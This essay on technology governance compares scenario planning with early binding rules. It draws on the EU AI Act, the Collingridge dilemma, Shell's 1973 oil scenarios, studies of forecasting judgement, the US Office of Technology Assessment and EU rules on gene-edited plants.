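# Scenario planning and early binding rules as responses to fast-moving AI capabilities

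## What scenario planning and binding rules do before the facts are known

Scenario planning and early binding rules are two ways for a government to handle a technology that changes faster than officials can study it. In scenario planning, officials describe several possible futures and look for decisions that would work acceptably in all or most of them. With early binding rules, they settle on the future they expect and place legal duties on developers before much harm has occurred. Both approaches are older than modern AI, and both can go wrong when events differ from what people expected.

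The European Union's AI Act is a recent example. In its April 2021 *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the European Commission called the framework "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices". But the law firm Linklaters noted in *European Parliament reaches deal on AI Act* that the draft had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. By late 2023 these models were among the most controversial points in the negotiations. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the 36-hour session that finally settled them.

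### Forecasts, scenarios and rules

Suppose a town lies between a river and a range of hills, and nobody knows how bad its floods will be. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, usually with a date or a probability, such as a 60 per cent chance that the river will top its banks within ten years. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans, not as a prediction. In one scenario for the town, wet winters push the river over its banks. In another, a summer cloudburst sends water down from the hills. In a third, the next twenty years are dry. Scenario planning means building several such accounts and checking which decisions do acceptably well across them.

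A binding rule is a legal duty, limit or ban that applies whether or not the people it covers agree, and that carries a penalty for breach. For example, a town council could ban new houses within 200 metres of a river and fine builders who ignore the ban. An early rule is one adopted before anyone has observed the harm at scale, as this ban would be if the council passed it before floods had damaged many houses.

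Here is how three possible decisions might fare in the three scenarios:

| Decision | River tops its banks | Cloudburst in the hills | Two dry decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall along the river | Prevents most damage | Traps the water inside the town | Large sum wasted |
| Ban on new houses near the river | Keeps damage from growing | Makes little difference | Good land stands empty |
| Sirens and a marked escape route | Saves lives, no houses | Saves lives, no houses | Small sum wasted |

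A flood wall is the best choice if the river rises and the worst if a cloudburst sends water down from the hills. Warning sirens save no houses, but they help in both floods and cost little if neither happens. A council that plans with scenarios would probably start with the sirens, giving up the best result in one future to avoid a terrible one in another. The exercise depends on the list of scenarios, since the wall would have looked fine if nobody had thought of the cloudburst.

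Vipul Naik's *Scenario planning* (2014) reviews several guides to the method and describes its usual conventions. Planners tend to write two or three scenarios. They separate what they can already count on, such as the slope of a town's hills and the number of houses by its river, from critical uncertainties such as rainfall, and they vary only the uncertainties. Some guides advise making the scenarios about equally likely, so probabilities of 25, 35 and 40 per cent would be acceptable but 1, 10 and 89 would not. Planners also list early indicators, the signs that would show which scenario is under way.

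Naik points out that these conventions involve some forecasting. Choosing equally likely scenarios requires a rough estimate of probability, and an early indicator amounts to a way of predicting the rest of a scenario from its opening. Naik sees the real contrast as between scenario planning and a single "Official Future" on which managers expect a whole company to bet. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman openly combine the two methods in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, joining scenario planning to crowdsourced forecasting, which pools many people's predictions. The research group Convergence Analysis, in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk), recommends scenarios for AI because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions there, though it too presents scenarios as a complement to forecasts.

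### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of why new technologies are hard to control. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he wrote that in a technology's early stages, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

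The argument assumes that nobody can know much about a technology's effects until many people are using it, and that by then the technology is hard to change. If both assumptions are true, a government has the most control over a technology before it knows much about the effects.

Genus and Stirling set out several reasons Collingridge gave for the power premise. Competition between firms or countries narrows the options considered, until the rivals are all trying to do the same thing slightly better. Experts with a stake in an established technology can shield it from criticism. Large projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to change after a mistake. Collingridge's examples included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

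Scenario planning responds to the information premise by helping officials find steps that make sense without the missing knowledge, though it cannot supply that knowledge. It does nothing about the power premise, because a scenario binds nobody. After the council finishes its exercise and buys the sirens, a developer can still put two hundred houses on the river bank.

Early rules address the power premise. A council that bans building on an empty river bank upsets a few landowners, while one that waits until the houses are up has to buy out or evict two hundred families of voters. But the information premise still applies to the early ban, since the council has to guess where the water will come from.

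Rules can also become entrenched. Firms hire staff and design products to comply with them, and agencies form to enforce them, so a rule based on a wrong guess can stay in place after evidence shows the guess was wrong. Genus and Stirling mention the case of lead. Kehoe was the field's one leading authority in the 1930s, and his findings came to determine the limit for safe exposure, but that limit was wrong. The case is a warning about any rule with a number in it, particularly when the number rests on the work of a few experts.

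A report on the risks of AI describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The technology advances quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so governments either act on thin evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait and intervene too late.

Some scholars think Collingridge distinguished too sharply between the early and late stages of a technology's development. Genus and Stirling cite Kiran, who holds that technology and society shape each other throughout development, so people from several disciplines can influence a technology midway. This is a good objection to treating the dilemma as inevitable. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that control usually gets harder with time, which is enough to make the choice of response matter.

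Collingridge advised governments to keep several technical options open, to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to fix, and to avoid commitments they cannot make in small steps. He also thought people could avoid big mistakes by studying similar past decisions, even when they knew little about the new technology. This is the main reason to look at genetic engineering or pandemic planning when considering AI.

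### The pacing problem and anticipatory governance

The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that the gap is widening because technologies are developing ever faster while legislatures are often gridlocked, regulation ossifies and courts move slowly. In Marchant's view, this leaves some problems under obsolete frameworks and others without meaningful oversight.

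The pacing problem is separate from the Collingridge dilemma, although each makes the other worse. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would avoid the pacing problem but still not know what to put in the law. In a slow parliament, the period when legislators know enough to act and can still do so easily may end before the bill is through committee. The pacing problem is therefore a reason to start early and to avoid rules that only a full legislative process can amend, since amending them will be as slow as passing them.

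Anticipatory governance means building foresight, public engagement and research on consequences into decisions about a technology while it is still developing. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2013), David Guston of Arizona State University defines it as a capacity spread through society to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston had developed the idea at a nanotechnology research centre, where researchers described plausible future scenarios, social scientists and humanities scholars worked alongside nanoscale scientists and engineers, and members of the public took part in deliberations. Guston argues that the approach may not be a complete solution but can help steer technology toward humane ends.

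One weakness is that none of the three activities obliges a developer to do anything. Genus and Stirling report a similar complaint about responsible innovation, a closely related movement in research policy. Critics find that public engagement stays marginal while other people make the key commitments elsewhere, often earlier in the process. In terms of the dilemma, these methods improve information but leave power largely unchanged.

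The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly richer countries, has since widened the idea. Its 2024 *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* has five elements: values, foresight and technology assessment, public engagement, international cooperation, and regulation that is "agile and adaptive". The framework thus makes scenario planning and binding rules parts of one programme. How much a government gains from combining them depends on whether the people who write the rules use the foresight.

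### How forecasts fail, and how to judge the response

Forecasts can be wrong about an event's timing, its kind or its driver, meaning its cause. Suppose a town council expects a serious river flood in about ten years. The forecast is wrong about timing if the flood comes in two years, and about kind if the water comes down the hill instead of from the river. It is wrong about the driver if the river floods on schedule after ordinary rainfall because a town upstream has paved over its fields. For a technology such as AI, the driver is whatever is making the systems more capable.

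Driver errors are easy to overlook because the headline prediction came true. They matter when a rule depends on the expected cause. If the council's ban takes effect only after a certain amount of rain, it will not take effect when the river rises for another reason.

Counting correct and incorrect forecasts is a poor way to judge officials, because forecasts influence what people do. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners assume high growth in demand and build supply to match, and consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. The forecast looks accurate, but the planners helped cause the growth. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a council moves families off a river bank and a flood then kills nobody, a forecast of deaths looks foolish even though it was the reason for the move.

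It is more useful to ask whether a response held up, which means that it still did acceptably after the forecast behind it had failed. There are four tests, and the town supplies an example of each:

- Aim: does the response bear on the danger that arrived? A ban on building by the river fails if the water comes from the hills.
- Timing: was it in place when people needed it? A ban that starts in year ten is no use in year two.
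- Cost: what did people give up for it, in the future that occurred? Empty plots through two dry decades are a high price, and a few idle sirens are a low one.
- Correction: how quickly and cheaply can someone fix it? A council can redraw its own flood map in an evening, but it may wait years for a national parliament to do it.

The tests of cost and correction owe much to Collingridge, who used "control cost" to mean the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the decision proves wrong.

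The word "acceptably" leaves room for argument. The sirens pass every test in both floods, but a family whose house is under water may still think the council failed. People who care most about preventing a disaster will put aim and timing first, while people who worry about stifling a useful technology will look at cost and correction. Much of the disagreement over early rules for AI is about how to weigh these tests, and better forecasts would not settle it.

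The following sections apply the four tests to responses from the 1970s onward in genetic engineering, computer exports, pandemic planning and AI. Few governments have had to choose only scenarios or only rules, and the two combine easily. The council could ban building near the river now, set a water level that would automatically extend the ban (a trigger), and commit to reviewing the map every five years (planned revision). Even the 2021 draft of the AI Act had what the European Commission called "flexible mechanisms" for adapting the law as the technology changed. But if a council can easily loosen a ban when the evidence changes, builders can also more easily persuade it to loosen the ban when the evidence hasn't changed.

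## Scenario planning from RAND and Shell to controlled tests, 1950s to 2010s

Scenario planning began in government, and companies took it up about a decade later. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, began describing possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them. He called these stories scenarios. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute and applied the method to social forecasting and public policy. His most controversial scenarios suggested that a country could win a nuclear war. Gaston Berger was developing a similar method in France over the same years, but his scenarios described futures worth aiming for and served as guides for public policy.

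The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made scenario planning famous in business after the 1973 oil crisis. By 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, said they used it, according to a survey cited by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, report "considerable self‐avowed confusion" among scholars about what a scenario is, and researchers have tested rather different things under the name of scenario planning.

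### The two-axis method, step by step

In the usual version of scenario planning, planners choose two uncertainties, take two possible outcomes for each, and combine them into four scenarios. Pierre Wack, an economist who worked at Shell's French subsidiary, describes in *Scenarios* (Harvard Business Review, 1985) how the subsidiary tried this in about 1970. The first uncertainty was whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil in France, would be plentiful or scarce. The second was whether the French government would keep its rules favouring national oil companies or have to liberalise them as a member of the European Community.

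Practical guides, such as the Asian Productivity Organization's *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning* (2021) and the process chart in Dawson's *Scenario planning in action* (2012), put the grid in the middle of a longer sequence of steps.

The planners start with the decision and a time horizon. Here the council wants to know what to buy for the next fifteen years, roughly how long a bus lasts.

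Then they list the driving forces, meaning anything that could change the answer. For the buses, these include passenger numbers, battery and diesel prices, drivers' wages, working from home and the age of the population. Some are nearly settled already. Everyone who will be over 65 in fifteen years is alive today, so the council can estimate their number fairly well and use the same figure in every story.

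The planners pick two uncertain forces that matter a great deal and don't depend much on each other. The council picks passenger numbers and the cost of electric buses compared with diesel ones. Diesel prices and the cost advantage of electric buses would be a bad pair, because expensive diesel increases that advantage, and two of the four combinations would hardly make sense.

Each combination then gets a name and a story explaining how the town got there. In the future called Last Bus, the big employers let their staff work from home, the shops near the station close, and a shortage of battery metals keeps electric buses expensive. The writers also check that each story is consistent, so if offices are empty but commuter buses are full, they have to explain who is riding the buses.

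Next the council tests its options against all four futures. One cautious option is to buy ten electric buses, lay a power cable big enough for thirty, and keep the best old diesels running.

| Future | Thirty diesel buses | Thirty electric buses | Ten electric buses and the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush Hour: many passengers, cheap electric | High fuel bills for fifteen years | Best result | Some breakdowns while the council orders more |
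| Old Faithful: many passengers, dear electric | Best result | Full buses, but costly | Ten costly buses, the rest diesel |
| Spare Seats: few passengers, cheap electric | Idle buses and high fuel bills | Idle buses | Best result |
| Last Bus: few passengers, dear electric | Idle buses | Worst result | Ten costly buses and a cable nobody needs |

Finally, the planners name early signs to watch. Season-ticket sales and office leases would show where passenger numbers are going, and suppliers' quotes for replacement batteries would show the trend in cost. The council could make the battery quotes a trigger by agreeing now to order ten more electric buses if the quotes fall below a set figure two years in a row.

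The cautious option is best in only one future but, like the flood sirens, is never disastrous. The exercise is only as good as its list of futures, and none of the four includes a national ban on diesel engines.

Wack was disappointed with the French version for a different reason. Crossing two obvious uncertainties produced what he called "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". The bus grid has the same fault. Any councillor already knew that electric buses were a good buy if they turned out cheap. The council needs to know whether that is likely, and the grid doesn't help with that.

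### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

Shell set up its planning department in 1959, and its early exercises extrapolated past trends, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. In 1965 the company added a computerised system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead. Oil projects take longer than that, so Shell also commissioned studies of the year 2000 and then asked a dozen of its larger companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead. These studies predicted that spare oil capacity would soon run out, that producers would gain more power than buyers, and that the Gulf states would limit output. Shell began trying out scenarios in 1971, and Wack, who by then headed the scenario group, started from these predictions.

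Wack's first set of four scenarios looked respectable, but Shell's top managers could not see what to do with it. His group then studied the producing countries one by one, asking how much oil each had and how much money each could usefully spend. No country had plenty of both oil and uses for the money. The group expected Saudi Arabia to earn more than it could spend, so oil left in the ground might serve it better than money in a bank. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, and it would want higher prices. Output could therefore stop growing even if no producer was hostile to the West.

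In September 1972 the group presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate a price agreement. The B family assumed there would be enough oil, and the planners wrote it largely to show managers how implausible that was. One B scenario needed what Wack called three miracles, the first of them in exploration. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30 per cent chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, and only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces. If the odds were independent, the chance of succeeding in just three provinces would be under 3 per cent.

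By 1973 Wack's group was certain a disruption would come and unsure only of its date, its size and how governments and companies would react. It compared Shell to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. It also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure Shell's regret if it prepared too early. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen response and the loss from the best response to the future that occurs.

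The shock came that autumn, about two years earlier than in the 1972 scenarios. In the scenarios, the scheduled renegotiation triggered the crisis, but a political oil embargo set it off first. The scenarios were right about the underlying cause, though, because supply was tight and producers stood to gain from restricting it.

Wack's article claims much less for Shell's scenarios than the popular accounts that grew from it. The magazine's introduction says that Shell's managers were ready for "the eventuality—if not the timing" of the crisis. But Wack reports that, in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on them. He thought the 1973 set worked better because it addressed managers' deepest worries, but he adds that the events of October convinced any who still doubted. Shell also warned the governments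 of the big oil-consuming countries, and Wack's group concluded that those governments would react only after the fact.

He credits the exercise with pushing Shell to decentralise further, so that each national company could respond to its own market. He also credits it with preparing Shell for a deeper recession than it would otherwise have expected. In the early 1980s a team under Arie de Geus audited Shell's use of scenarios and attributed the lack of strategic action mainly to the decision-making that followed them. Most companies have the same trouble turning scenarios into decisions, according to strategy+business.

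Shell's response did well on aim, the first of the four tests considered here, because it addressed the danger that arrived. Its timing was mixed, because many managers had not acted when the embargo began. The phantom scenarios show that the planners at least considered the cost of being early. It is hard to judge from Wack's account how cheaply Shell could have reversed its preparations.

### Why one success is weak evidence

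Shell's own book marking forty years of scenarios lists 1973 as a "scenario success", but it's not clear that the scenarios deserve the credit. The long-range studies Shell ran before it adopted the method had already produced the essential finding, that the oil market was about to turn in the producers' favour. Wack's group then got its results by narrowing the range of futures. It called one family of scenarios implausible, dropped most of it, and told managers that a disruption was coming. That looks more like a well-argued forecast than like scenario planning, which is meant to keep several futures open. Perhaps the scenarios mainly helped get managers to listen to the forecast.

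The account also comes from Wack, who directed the planning group and wrote about it twelve years after the crisis, when everyone knew the outcome.

The larger problem is selection. Judging the method from company histories would require counting the firms that used scenarios and were surprised anyway, and the firms that got through 1973 without them, but people rarely write those histories. Shell's later record is less impressive, at least to its critics. One of them, Stockman, argued in E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming* that the scenario team had focused so much on climate change that it missed the threat of a collapse in demand like the one the Covid-19 pandemic brought.

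Broader data don't help much. Phadnis and colleagues mention a field study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but point out that stronger firms may be more likely to do scenario planning. They also note that so many outside factors affect a strategy's outcome that nobody can judge the planning process by its results alone. Users are divided. In a 2013 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40 per cent of executives described scenario planning as having little effectiveness. McKinsey blames inexperience for much of this, which may be right, but a consultancy has an interest in that explanation.

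### Experiments on judgement

Experiments have tested a narrower claim, that working with scenarios improves people's judgement. The best-known result counts against it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political experts' predictions, had experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to a summary by Econlib (2006), the probabilities each expert gave before the exercise added up to about 100 per cent, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent.

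If each probability was inflated in the same proportion, an outcome that an expert rated at 40 per cent should have been rated at about 25 per cent. Officials who budgeted for each danger according to these figures would spend over 50 per cent more than they intended. The experts also raised their probabilities for things that did not happen, so their accuracy fell.

Tetlock argues that vivid detail makes people neglect the alternatives. In a scenario where Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario and Alberta explores ties with the United States, each new step makes the story easier to picture. But each step also makes the story less probable, because every part has to come true. Shell's planners used this reasoning when they dismissed the scenario with three miracles, but Tetlock's experts overlooked it.

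Predictions suffered most among specialists whom Tetlock calls foxes, open-minded people who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually predict better than hedgehogs, who reason from one big theory, but in this exercise the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the strange possibilities. This is a problem for anyone who recommends scenarios as a cure for closed minds, since open-minded experts on the subject are the people one would want to take part.

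This error is easy to catch by adding up the numbers. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting project that gave participants less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training covered driving forces, best and worst cases, and making the options' probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Evidence that training reduces people's biases is thin, but Collins counts this project as a rare exception.

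A second group of experiments concerns overconfidence. Managers asked for a range that will contain next year's profit margin nine times out of ten usually give one that is too narrow. In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported results suggesting that scenarios help correct this. As Phadnis and colleagues describe the work, MBA students chose strategic issues that mattered to them, forecast quantities such as market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. There was no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges because they had spent longer thinking. In the notes to *Scenario planning*, a 1995 article for managers, Schoemaker says that people asked for reasons why an extreme outcome might occur sometimes narrow their ranges instead, because they don't believe the reasons they come up with.

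Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found that people who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than people who read none. Their 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then made forecasts for the next fifty years on subjects such as the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

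In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) noticed that in earlier studies confidence fell when people wrote their own scenarios and rose when researchers gave them finished ones. If this pattern is real, it is a problem for the common government practice of having a small team write scenarios and send them to departments, because reading them might make people more confident. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that the earlier results on accuracy were mixed, with one study showing an improvement, one a decline, and two, including Schoemaker's, no effect.

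In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people predicted product demand or a stock index assuming a best or worst case. Those who had also seen the opposite case made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. A two-axis grid always presents opposite cases, so this problem probably affects its users too.

Newby-Clark and colleagues also ran their own experiments on worst cases. In the first, 81 students each picked an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for finishing it. The realistic scenarios looked much like the best cases. The students then predicted when they would finish, and those who had written worst cases were no more cautious than the rest. On average, the students expected to finish more than a day early but finished almost exactly at the deadline. A fifth of them missed it,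 though none had predicted they would.

In a later experiment, people took pessimistic scenarios seriously only when predicting how long someone else would take to finish a task. The experiment involved essays rather than ministry budgets, but the finding suggests that officials should have outsiders assess the worst case for their own projects.

The evidence on framing bias is more favorable to scenario planning. Framing bias is the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on how they are worded. For example, a plan that keeps 90 of 100 jobs sounds better than one that loses 10. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did. Phadnis and colleagues note that the improvement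 in quality was self-reported, so the students may only have felt that they were deciding better.

All of these studies except Tetlock's relied mostly on students, but Phadnis and colleagues studied people who make such decisions for a living. They ran three workshops for US transport agencies, where experts such as freight executives and government planners assessed roads, railways and ports over a thirty-year horizon. Each expert gave an opinion beforehand, spent the morning in a group working with a single scenario, and then saw how the other groups had judged the same investments under their own scenarios. Within each group, people used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments and to veto up to three as wasteful.

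Average confidence hardly changed. At an ocean port, where the experts considered 15 investments, it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, although 198 of the 285 individual judgements had changed. Working with one scenario tended to push people towards the investments that suited it. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment their group found useful, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent for changed judgements overall. When they changed their minds about one the group found wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes went against it. Experts who were already certain, whom a scenario exercise most needs to reach, changed their minds only about half as often as the group as a whole.

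The third workshop, at a federal agency, concerned flexibility. Twenty-seven experts recommended how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, choosing from four strategies that ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside. Before the workshop, 65 per cent of the recommendations were for specific projects, the least flexible choice. Afterwards that share fell to 50 per cent, and support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

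This is probably the most useful finding for governments, because a flexible commitment is easier to correct when a forecast fails. The finding still needs some caution. The workshops fed into real planning, so the researchers could not have a control group. The experts were not accountable for their recommendations. Looking for investments that work in every scenario may also nudge people towards flexible answers, whether or not those answers are wise.

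### The defenders' reply and how to test it

Defenders say that most of these experiments miss the point, because scenarios are meant to widen people's thinking, not to produce probabilities. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) states that scenarios "are not projections, predictions, or preferences". Harvard Business Review (2013) also said that Shell's version was never really about predicting the future. De Geus, whose team had audited the use of scenarios at Shell, described their purpose as "changing minds, not making plans". Michael Jefferson, who worked with scenarios at Shell and elsewhere for fifty years, makes a milder case in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He says that nobody can foresee the future with certainty, but that alternative scenarios can bring out opportunities and obstacles.

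The reply deals with part of Tetlock's result. A council that never assigns probabilities to its four bus futures cannot have them add up to 158 percent. But choosing usually involves some rough view of likelihood. A council that pays for a cable big enough for thirty buses is betting that it will eventually need one. Planners can do without probabilities only when one option is acceptable in every future, and there is often no such option if they list the futures honestly.

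In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose that planners keep using scenarios but combine them with probability judgements. The scenarios describe what could happen, and forecasters estimate how likely each possibility is.

Derbyshire and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, came close to testing the claim that scenario planning widens thinking. In a controlled experiment that simulated a scenario exercise, they asked people for extreme outcomes of various driving forces and varied one word of the request. People asked for "plausible" extremes gave much the same values as people asked for "probable" ones, but asking for "surprising" extremes changed the answers. Guides to scenario planning commonly ask for plausible futures, so many exercises may widen people's thinking less than their organisers suppose.

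A fuller test would randomly assign planning teams in similar agencies to spend a day either working through scenarios or reading and discussing ordinary briefings on the same subject. Both groups would then list the dangers they saw, give ranges for a few important quantities, and choose among options with real money at stake. A few years later, researchers would check which teams had listed what happened and whose ranges contained the outcomes. If the scenario teams gave wider ranges that contained no more of the outcomes, the exercise would only have made them less confident. If the exercise helped, those teams should also notice sooner when events depart from the plan and spend less to change course.

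Phadnis and colleagues suggest easier steps, such as recording experts' reasons as well as their conclusions, since a good exercise might change the reasons first. They also want to know how long a workshop's effect lasts once people return to their ordinary work, and whether regular use of scenarios, as at Shell, has more effect than a one-day workshop.

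## Technology assessment and early rules on genes and computers, 1972 to 2026

The scenario experiments lasted hours or days, and few people had to act on the results. Governments have run much longer trials of foresight and early rules, though without control groups. From 1972 to 1995 the US Congress paid an office to study the consequences of new technologies but gave it no regulatory power. European legislators wrote binding rules on genetic engineering that turned out to cover plants nobody had in mind. American officials limited the speed of the computers that companies could sell to certain countries, and repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary computers reached it.

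### The Office of Technology Assessment

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely consequences to inform legislators or the public. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for this purpose in October 1972, after members had complained for a decade that they lacked their own scientific advice. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money". In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by experts from the executive agencies. Both remarks appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

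Congress expected technology's effects to grow larger and more pervasive, and it assumed that members would make better laws if they learned about those effects early. It asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for "early indications" of the probable benefits and harms.

Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Only a committee chair, the board or the director could start a study, and the director had to consult the board first. Staff defined the questions, hired contractors, gathered expert opinion and sent the work out for peer review. OTA's reports described the options open to Congress without recommending one. Its budget grew from $2 million in the 1974 fiscal year to $21.3 million in 1995, and Congress capped its staff at 143 from 1985.

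OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. It is hard to say how much Congress used them, because OTA made no recommendations that a historian could compare with votes. The Congressional Research Service credits these documents with helping to shape public debate and laws on national security, energy, the environment and health care. It had no obvious reason to be generous, since OTA's critics later proposed it as a replacement for OTA. In 1979 Representative Morris Udall, who chaired OTA's board, testified that OTA was on a "decisive and effective course". The same year Senator Jim Sasser, who oversaw its budget, passed on complaints that most of its studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse.

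Supporters and critics of OTA agreed that it was slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and each Congress lasts two years. If a committee requested an 18-month study in March of a Congress's first year, it would receive the report in September of the second, two months before an election. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often came well after the decisions. OTA's staff also offered briefings, testimony and short memoranda. Early critics accused OTA of producing too many short analyses, and later ones accused it of neglecting committees in favour of long-range studies.

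The second director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Russell Peterson, wanted more independence and a return to the idea of early warning. He had OTA issue its own list of subjects that needed attention, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*. The list ranged from uses of technology in space to technology's effects on inflation and employment.

OTA's worst quarrel was over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, which an OTA study viewed sceptically. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's general quality control but accused some staff of trying to discredit the shield. Three analysts reviewed the study at the OTA director's request and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Decades later, Representative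 Rush Holt said OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. OTA had no power over the programme, but its forecast made it enemies among the Republicans, who took control of Congress in 1995.

Republican leaders wanted to cut spending, and the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, told members that OTA had done a good job but duplicated the work of other agencies. Representative Amo Houghton offered a compromise that would have cut OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved its analysts to the Congressional Research Service. Senate appropriators objected that the merger would substantially harm the Service,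 and the transfer failed. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to its staff's account in *The OTA Legacy*.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office with a single line in a spending bill. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final act included none of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken on part of OTA's work. It published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year.

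Congress had been right about technology but wrong about how it would treat its own advisory office. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost little and studied relevant subjects, since committees raised them, but its timing was poor. Its studies were not binding, so mistakes were easy to correct, but nobody had to read the sound studies either. Congress also found it easy to abolish the office.

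Real-time technology assessment was meant to provide advice earlier. David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed that analysts study a technology's consequences while the research is under way, so that scientists can adjust the research as they go. Guston's nanotechnology centre put this into practice. The method shortens the time between a finding and a decision because the advice goes to scientists in the laboratory, but they are free to ignore it. Good evidence that the method works would be a list of projects that scientists changed or dropped because of it, not just accounts of workshops and public deliberations.

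### Genetically modified plants

In the mid-1970s, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions for research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. They feared that it might create dangerous organisms. US officials then issued research guidelines, which they relaxed in stages as the hazard failed to appear. They could do this without a new law each time.

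The European Union wrote its caution about genetically modified organisms into law, adopting a directive in 1990 on releasing them into the environment and replacing it in 2001. In 2003 it added rules on modified food and feed and on tracing and labelling the products. Developers need a risk assessment and an authorisation before putting a modified plant on the market. These duties depend mainly on how the plant was made, so legislators were in effect forecasting that the method would remain a good guide to the risk.

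That forecast was reasonable in 2001, when genetic modification usually meant transgenesis, the insertion of genes from a species that could not cross with the plant. Genome editing has since let breeders alter DNA at a chosen place, and some of the alterations are the same as natural mutations. Suppose a breeder finds a wheat plant with a useful mutation, and a laboratory edits another wheat plant to give it exactly the same DNA sequence. The edited plant needs an authorisation and the other does not, although an inspector could not distinguish them with any laboratory test.

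The 2001 directive exempted some older ways of producing mutations, and it was unclear whether the exemption included genome editing. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and others took the French government to court over the question. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive covered organisms made with mutation techniques that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since its adoption. Legislators had written the law with transgenic plants in mind, but it now clearly covered plants with no foreign genes, a kind of product they had failed to forecast.

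Correcting this took a long time. The European Commission lists the steps on its page about the legislation. National governments asked for a study in November 2019, and the Commission published it in April 2021. The study concluded that the existing law was not fit for plants from certain new techniques and that its requirements could be disproportionate. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament and governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025 and adopted the law on 17 June 2026. It entered into force a month later but will apply only from 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the court ruling. Until then, the old rules still cover edited plants.

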